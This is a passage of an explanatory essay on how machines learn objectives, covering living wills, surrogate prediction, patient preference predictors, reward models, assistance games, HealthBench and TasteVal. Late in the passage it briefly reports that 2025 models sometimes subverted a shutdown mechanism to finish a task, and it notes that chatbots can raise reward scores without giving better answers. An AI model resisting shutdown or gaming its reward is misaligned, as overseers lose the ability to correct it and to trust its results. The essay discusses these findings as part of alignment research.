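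The stability of patients' wishes also depends on what they are asked. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, at least 80% gave stable ratings to aims such as staying independent and being comfortable, but only 61% were stable on how important it was to extend life. Ratings of comfort had little room to change because nearly everyone valued it throughout. Knowing how much a patient wants to live longer would often settle whether to use a ventilator, but knowing that they want to be comfortable seldom does.

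### Whether the document changes care

Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which patients with and without written instructions had similar tests, operations, costs and lengths of stay. In another, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with their living wills. The 2026 review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

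Doctors don't seem to ignore living wills deliberately. Joan Teno and colleagues found that the wording was often too vague to apply, and that relatives were sometimes absent or overwhelmed. Doctors and families also didn't think the time had come to use the document until the patient was plainly dying, when further treatment looked pointless anyway. This delay is mainly a problem of prediction. Even on the day before death, a typical patient with heart failure appears to have a 50% chance of living another six months. A patient's wishes about terminal illness may be clear and lasting, but they are little use if nobody can tell when the illness has become terminal.

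### Conversations and proxies

One reply to this criticism is that the form matters less than the discussion around it. In *advance care planning*, patients talk through their goals with doctors and family, and may record them. But when James Tulsky and colleagues recorded experienced doctors discussing the subject with patients, the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctors did most of the talking. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

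Planning may still help families. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which living wills reduced the distress of relatives who had recently withdrawn life support. They aren't persuaded by the finding that living wills make patients and relatives more confident, because that confidence seems unrelated to whether the relatives know what the patient wants.

Fagerlin and Schneider prefer a *durable power of attorney*, which names a proxy to make the decisions. It is cheap and simple, and the proxy will know more when deciding than the patient could have known in advance. In terms of the expected-payoff rule, though, most of that extra knowledge is about the state, such as how the patient is responding to treatment. The proxy still has to estimate the patient's payoffs.

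They would keep living wills for the few people whose condition is plain, whose crisis is close and whose wishes are strong and specific. Someone in the last weeks of a familiar illness has few situations left to foresee and little time to change their mind, so both conditions for a well-specified objective are much easier to meet.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what he or she wants, so they test relatives on imaginary cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and *surrogates*, the people who would decide for them. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in situations such as a coma after a stroke. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers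 and were right about 68% of the time, across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and discussing those wishes beforehand didn't help. In a randomised trial that Fagerlin and Schneider describe, surrogates who could consult the patient's living will were no more accurate than those who couldn't. Emergency doctors who had never met the patient were more accurate with a living will, so the document may be most useful to strangers.

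Part of the trouble may be that relatives rely on their own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' views about life with dementia seem to affect whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment.

The share of correct answers is hard to interpret without knowing how much patients agree with one another. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of decisions about strokes, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been slightly more accurate. *Kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.18 for this question.

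The 68% for surrogates is also close to the 71% of patients' preferences that stayed the same over time, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies. If patients often change their answers, a relative or machine that relies on the earlier ones can't be expected to predict their later wishes very accurately.

### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. Surveys showed that most Americans wouldn't want life-saving treatment if they would never again be able to reason, remember or communicate. The rule therefore predicted that patients would want treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and would otherwise refuse. In scenarios that the rule covered, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates.

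Surrogates probably scored above their usual 68% because these scenarios were easier. The scenarios also suited a rule that gives everyone the majority's answer. In one survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule gets the other quarter wrong, even those who had clearly explained their view to a spouse.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted large surveys to record people's characteristics, values and experiences along with their wishes in imaginary medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want.

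### Predicting from a person's own words

Critics objected that a patient's age, sex and religion aren't the patient's reasons for wanting anything. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on the individual patient's emails, social media posts, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors or answers to questionnaires. Engineers could give medical material more weight by training on it more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences were.

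In one example, a woman of 26 has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. A population model might predict that most women like her would refuse, even though her own writing might suggest that she would accept.

### What researchers had built by 2026

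In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues reported the first predictor to use machine learning. They built three versions using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, all over 50, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*. One version used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added more about personal preferences. Each predicted whether participants would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

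The test compared the predictions with survey answers from reasonably healthy people, not with the wishes of patients facing the decision. The test's difficulty depends on how evenly those answers were divided. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be 65% accurate. If some wanted it because they overestimated their chances, a model that matched their answers would reproduce the mistake.

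Work on a personalised language model is less advanced. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation gets about 68% right. Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of around 85% on medical wishes would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but 68% would be roughly the same as the surrogates' score.

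Researchers at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, plan to test models on patient data. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, they aim to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. The researchers can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it, so the test will leave out everyone who dies.

When Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues surveyed the field in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), no hospital had adopted a preference predictor for real decisions. They attribute this more to how the predictors are designed than to the technology. In their view, most proposals copy the living will by producing a few general preferences for use in every setting. They would instead design each predictor for a particular place and timescale, such as an intensive care unit treating severe brain injuries.

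### A prediction is not a decision

Even an accurate prediction might fail to respect a patient. Some critics argue that a decision should follow from the patient's own reasons, which a machine can't appreciate. Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard than people apply to relatives. If a daughter knows that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors take her word into account even if she can't explain why he would.

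A patient may also care who decides. In two large studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to family and doctors, even if it departed from their own wishes. But Earp and colleagues cite another study in which only 22% still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often relatives are wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let patients rule out sources such as social media. Ballantyne and Style suggest having the model draft a living will while the person can still correct it. The person would then make the decision, though the draft could go out of date.

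It isn't obvious what the model should predict. Someone might refuse an injection because they are terrified of needles, even though they badly want the cure. Earp and colleagues say the model should follow the patient's deeper values and recommend the injection. That is closer to estimating how much the patient values each outcome than to predicting a choice. But the Swiss test, like the tests of relatives, scored predictions against people's stated choices, so a model that correctly discounted a fear could be marked wrong.

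### Old data and undue authority

A personalised model learns mostly from what people wrote before they became ill, and illness can change their wishes. Social media posts may also reflect how someone wanted to appear. Earp and colleagues answer that the data could include the patient's last weeks, that relatives rely on old memories too, and that people also try to make a good impression when they fill in a living will. These are fair points about the alternatives, but they don't solve the problem for a healthy woman of 26 who collapses at home, because she wrote all her emails before she could know how she would feel after six months in hospital.

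*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a different objection. If a patient's records show what they want, people can read them, and if the records don't, the model has nothing to work from. This seems too simple, because ten thousand emails might contain many weak clues that no relative has time to find and combine. But the objection is a good reason to have the model show the passages behind its prediction, so that the family can judge them.

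Families and doctors may also treat a prediction as an order. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) worry that people facing a painful choice will find a direct, numerical answer hard to resist. Language models can also give confident-sounding answers when the evidence is weak. Earp and colleagues propose that the model report its uncertainty, that families be offered counselling and that people remain responsible for the decision. The experiment on monitoring recommendations suggested that the last safeguard may be weaker than it sounds.

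Some surrogates may resist more than this worry assumes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five wouldn't use one because they had chosen what they thought was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

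### Where the comparison with machines fails

The record of living wills is good evidence that people struggle to set payoffs for situations they have never experienced, but weaker evidence against fixed objectives in general. Living wills often fail because people don't write them, or because nobody finds or follows them. Software doesn't have those problems. A bank's program, for example, has its payoffs available for every payment.

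Reliably following a patient's instruction can make a mistake in it worse. Suppose a man writes "no ventilator" because he dreads a slow decline, and then has an allergic reaction and needs a ventilator for one day. A doctor who reads the document will probably realise that he didn't mean it to cover this case, but a machine that had only the instruction would follow it and let him die.

Owners of a machine can usually learn from its results. A bank that loses good customers can raise the cost it assigns to wrongly refusing a payment and apply the new figure to the next one. A patient who has lost the ability to decide can't revise a living will, and often nobody can find out whether following it was right. The patient may also have become a very different person from the one who signed it, which is why some philosophers doubt that the earlier self should have the final say. Living wills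 are therefore a poor guide to how well a bank can set payoffs for card fraud. They are more relevant to machines that make rare, irreversible decisions, because the owners can't correct their instructions afterwards.

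## Whether machines can learn objectives that people cannot write down

A patient who can't write a useful living will may still know whether to accept a treatment when a doctor offers it. Similarly, people can't state many of their payoffs in general terms, but each choice they make reveals something about those payoffs. A machine might learn them from a large enough record of choices.

Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "no machine can form those payoffs", though they limited the claim to the technology of the time. They also explained how this could change. Suppose concert software recommends the park, and the organiser overrules it because many of the audience can't walk across a field. The software now has an example of a concert that belongs in the hall. With enough examples, it can predict when the organiser would object and stop recommending the park for those concerts. Prediction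 then replaces judgment without anyone having written down what the audience's comfort is worth.

A company could design its software to speed this up. The software could make more recommendations, which would give people more to overrule and so reveal hidden costs. It could also sometimes withhold its prediction, which would reveal the opportunities people spot without one.

Agrawal and colleagues also saw limits. A machine may never see enough examples of a rare event, such as a presidential election. If a hidden cost turns up in one decision in 1,000, and the software needs 30 examples to recognise it, the software needs about 30,000 decisions. A large bank may make that many in an hour, but an organiser with 50 concerts a year would take 600 years. People concerned about privacy may also refuse to share the data the machine needs, and workers who expect software to replace them have a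 reason to sabotage its training.

Language models are less limited by rare events because they also learn from what other people have written. A model that has read about wheelchairs and muddy fields may not need 30 examples from one organiser. In the Justified Posteriors interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Goldfarb admits he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He now accepts that machines can in principle learn to predict judgment with enough data, an idea he credits to Prat. But there may never be enough data, people's tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had chosen differently.

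### Scores fitted to people's choices

Developers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback use a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula usually links the scores to people's choices. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

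If A and B have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either. If A scores 1.1 more than B, the chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.1}) \approx 1/1.33$, or about 75%.

The formula is a special case of a common assumption about human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the general version, which multiplies the utilities by a number $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0, people choose at random, and as it grows, they choose the better option more reliably. In the Bradley-Terry formula, $\beta$ is 1.

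To fit the scores, developers penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual choice. If 75 of 100 people choose A, the average penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.80 when A's score is 3 higher, and 0.56 when it is 1.1 higher. No other gap gives a lower average penalty than 1.1, so the fitting produces that gap.

Reward models largely meet the completeness condition, at least in form. If A scores 1.1 higher than B and B scores 1.1 higher than C, then A scores 2.2 higher than C, so the model predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C even if nobody has compared them. It can also score an answer that nobody has seen. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people comparing responses usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows its instructions, and that the resulting scores are unlikely to hold in other contexts.

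The sizes of the scores are also less informative than they look. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that choices without errors reveal only the order in which a person ranks the options. Bradley-Terry gets the sizes from how often people's choices differ, regardless of why they differ. Suppose 75 people each gain 1 from answer A instead of B, and the other 25 each lose 10. The total effect of choosing A is −175, but A still scores 1.1 higher than B. This is a serious defect for a machine that has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

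Reward models still require developers to set the objective in advance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that developers fix the training signal when they collect the data, so the finished system works from a "static snapshot" of preferences. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. In both methods, people judge individual cases during data collection, and training turns their judgments into a standard that the system applies to later cases. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain, but until they do, the system applies the old standard. The score is also a proxy for what people prefer, so a chatbot can learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

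### Machines that ask before acting

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share one objective but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the objective from the person's choices, and it can ask before it acts.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters. Throwing them out is worth 10 if the owner considers them clutter and −10 if the owner treasures them. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The robot knows what is in the box, so it is uncertain only about the payoff. If it asks whether to throw the letters out, the owner says yes or no, and the robot obeys.

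| Robot's estimate that the letters are clutter | Throw them out | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60% confidence, asking is much better than acting, because the owner can stop the robot from destroying something precious. At 95%, asking is better only if the owner is reliable. With these stakes, a robot whose best guess is to throw the letters out should ask only if the owner's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

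Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern for a machine that learns a person's utility function from a record of choices. If the person never errs, asking is always at least as good as acting. If the person sometimes errs, a machine that is certain of the objective never does best by asking, and an uncertain one should ask only when it has enough to learn. Asking is less worthwhile when it takes up the person's time. If the lost time lowers the payoff to the letters' owner by 1 per question, the robot at 95% should throw the letters out even if the owner never errs.

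They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine saw a simulated person make 30 imperfect choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or ask. Machines that tracked their uncertainty about the person's utility, even approximately, often asked, while those that kept only a single best guess never did. The simulated people had the kind of utility function that the machines assumed, but designers can't count on that with real people.

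Assistance games relax both conditions. Nobody has to state every payoff, because the machine treats the gaps as uncertainty, and the person can supply a payoff after the situation arises. But the designers still have to give the machine a range of possible objectives that includes the right one. If the robot's designers never considered sentimental value, the robot will treat the letters as clutter, with no uncertainty that would lead it to ask. The approach also depends on the person knowing the answer, and many patients facing an unfamiliar treatment don't.

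People may also struggle to answer because two options are on a par. If they have to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to ask. They propose letting people reply that they can't choose and having the machine learn several utility functions at once. In a demonstration with 100 simulated choices, their software recovered the shapes of two hidden functions.

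A machine that asks can still choose its questions badly. Suppose it can propose a plan with a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the user, or one with a 60% chance of being worth 10, and the user will turn down a bad plan. The first proposal is worth 0.9 on average and the second is worth 6, but a machine designed to win approval would propose the first. Benavoli and colleagues call favoring the plan most likely to be approved the "corporate" strategy, because it leads to many more messages and companies may earn more when people use a system often.

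In the basic game, a person has no reason to mislead the machine, since it is trying to maximise that person's utility. This is consistent with the warning about sabotage, because a worker who trains a replacement is teaching a machine to serve the employer and so doesn't share its objective.

Benavoli and colleagues would still settle one payoff in advance, by ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. They cite an experiment in which leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

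### Principles that a model interprets

Developers can also write principles in ordinary language and leave a language model to apply them. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model drafts an answer, uses the principles to criticise the draft, and revises it. The developers then train the model on its revisions. The rubrics developers use for medical answers are another version of this approach.

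Suppose a principle says that the assistant shouldn't encourage anyone to delay urgent care, and a man asks for stretches to relieve a tight chest and a numb left arm. The principle doesn't mention stretching, but a capable model can still recognise a possible heart attack and work out that a helpful list of exercises would be a terrible answer. The machine is judging case by case, because it works out how good each answer is after it sees the case. This also provides some of what a coded objective lacks, since a model can consider what the people who wrote a principle evidently meant, as a court does with a contract.

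The people who write the principles no longer have to set payoffs in advance. They only have to set the principles, which may last much longer. Whether the objective is complete then depends on how well the model interprets them. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported that strong models struggled to match human judgments on subtle moral questions. Models have improved enormously since then, but without a theory of what counts as good moral reasoning, developers can still check them only against human judgments, which are often wrong.

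### What HealthBench measured

The largest test of written criteria is in medicine. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 medical conversations and draws on the work of 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points.

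A physician scoring answers to a man with a tight chest might give 9 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 4 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for suggesting exercises. An answer that does the first two scores 13, and one that tells him to call an ambulance and stretch while he waits scores 1. The physician has written down scores for this conversation without a formula for all of medicine.

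The language model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. To check its grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether particular answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 scores "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). About 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always gave that verdict would be right about 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

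Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of the cases. A model that agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another is a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but it can make the same mistakes they do.

Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why the physicians disagreed. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient graders weren't the cause. The wording and subject of the criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Judging by how often physicians split, roughly a quarter of that 81.8% reflects real differences in whether answers met a criterion, rather than disagreement between physicians.

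Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Some disagreements that look like clashes of values may therefore disappear once someone asks the patient another question. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest could come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which couldn't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

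Physicians had already written the criteria for each HealthBench conversation, so the benchmark is better evidence that a model can apply criteria than that it can work out payoffs unaided. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an OpenAI figure of more than 40 million people a day using ChatGPT for health questions, which is 8,000 times the number of conversations in HealthBench. Nobody can write separate criteria for each of those people, so in daily use a model has to rely on general principles or decide for itself what matters in the conversation.

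OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It uses clinicians' own conversations with models, and at least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The physicians who write such criteria also choose whose payoffs count. A patient might care less than a physician about a thorough answer and more about not being frightened.

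### Research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of research taste on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

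In the economists' terms, this is mostly prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems and the scoring rules, so the model had to predict which experiment would raise the score, without deciding what a result was worth. They also tested that ability directly by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of that forecast and the lowest error that random variation allows.

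In a further test that came closer to judgment, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from the models on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had known the scoring rule. Both models built their own tests of progress in almost every run, but they were still trying to guess a scoring rule that someone else had set.

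TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of which problems are worth solving, where judgment matters most. *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines that choice by comparing models' research proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. A high score means that a model anticipated what researchers would choose, but the paper notes that this doesn't make the choices good. Experts also compared the proposals that matched no paper with the papers that matched no proposal, without knowing which ideas came from models. They rated the models' ideas as less feasible and less likely to succeed. These ratings are predictions of how the work would turn out, and don't measure how valuable success would be.

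### Whether preferences are the right target

Reward models and assistance games are both designed to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for an AI system with a broad role. They say preferences come from deeper values and reasons, which a record of choices may not reveal. A woman who takes the train instead of a plane may be worried about the climate or afraid of flying. If an airline introduced a plane with no emissions, a machine would need her reason to predict whether she would want to fly on it.

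Preferences also change. Sometimes people learn more about what they already wanted, and a machine could then aim for what they would choose if they were better informed. But someone who joins a monastery may come to want a different life, and neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. The machine can also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's stated preferences is a poor test, because it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. A news app could please its readers by finding good articles or by gradually giving them a taste for outrage, and they might rate it equally highly either way.

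Some preferences, such as an angry man's wish to hurt his neighbour, shouldn't be satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that each system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good general assistant would be open about its uncertainty, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise allows such standards to override preferences sometimes. The criticism still seems fair for most of the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that the majority didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

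The strongest theoretical case for using preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person and the machine have preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

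Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the theorem's assumptions, since people's preferences may be incomplete and hard to compare with one another. The theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about what is likely. Benavoli and colleagues partly answer the objection by keeping preferences but not requiring them to be complete. This helps with hard choices, but not with preferences that change or that nobody should satisfy.

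The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for limited tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also point out that developers already ask people which answers are more helpful or less harmful. These are judgments about a standard, even if developers call them preferences. The wording of the question can still change the result. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but fewer might say a good assistant should write them.

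Role standards don't remove the need for payoffs either. A good assistant respects a patient's choices and protects the patient from harm, but when a patient with an infected foot asks for help avoiding the hospital, somebody still has to decide how much danger is too much. Role standards give a better account of what the payoffs should reflect, but they still leave much to judgment.

### What Goldfarb and Gans leave to people

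Goldfarb expects people to keep a role even if machines become very good at predicting judgment. If machines are meant to help people, they need to learn from people what those people want. Much of any goal is implicit, and Goldfarb doesn't claim to know whether machines will be able to infer the implicit part.

In the Justified Posteriors interview, the economist Seth Benzell asks about a machine that sees protesters carrying umbrellas and wrongly concludes that it is raining. Goldfarb imagines that the machine controls a sprinkler and leaves it off, so the plants die. To Goldfarb, misreading the umbrellas is a failure of prediction, while judgment is deciding whether to pay for a better forecast or run the sprinkler anyway. Suppose the plants are worth 50, there is a 1% chance of such a mistake, and watering costs 0.20. The expected loss from not watering is 0.50, so it is better to water.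 The other interviewer, Andrey Fradkin, suggests that a model may already be able to make this decision. A model can do the arithmetic, but it has to get the plants' value from the owner or estimate it from what it knows about people.

Goldfarb also points out that when a company buys an AI system, it delegates some of its judgment to the supplier. He describes a manager at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now chooses among them. More than twenty suppliers a week pitch to the manager, and one or two succeed. The manager knows which decisions the staff insist on controlling and who has the power to resist a change. Goldfarb thinks AI is a long way from doing this job. A few developers may gain extraordinary power, because each model applies its developer's judgment wherever people use it.

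In *AI as strategist*, an article from early 2026, Gans still considers judgment the scarce resource. In a hypothetical retailer with thousands of stores, Gans would let AI decide how much stock each store needs, because managers can soon see whether the forecasts are right. People would decide whether the brand suits a new country. For decisions in between, such as which proven supply-chain technology to buy, AI could choose unless a person vetoed it. Where staff distrust a machine, Gans suggests giving it formal control for a time, under human oversight, so that it can build a track record.

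These recommendations come from a theoretical model that assumes people are better than machines at persuading colleagues and understanding culture. Language models may already have weakened the assumption about persuasion. The proposed track record also works best for decisions with quick, clear results, which need it least. A store runs out of milk within days if the forecast is bad, but a retailer may wait ten years to learn whether it should have entered a country, and even then its directors may disagree about whether the venture succeeded.
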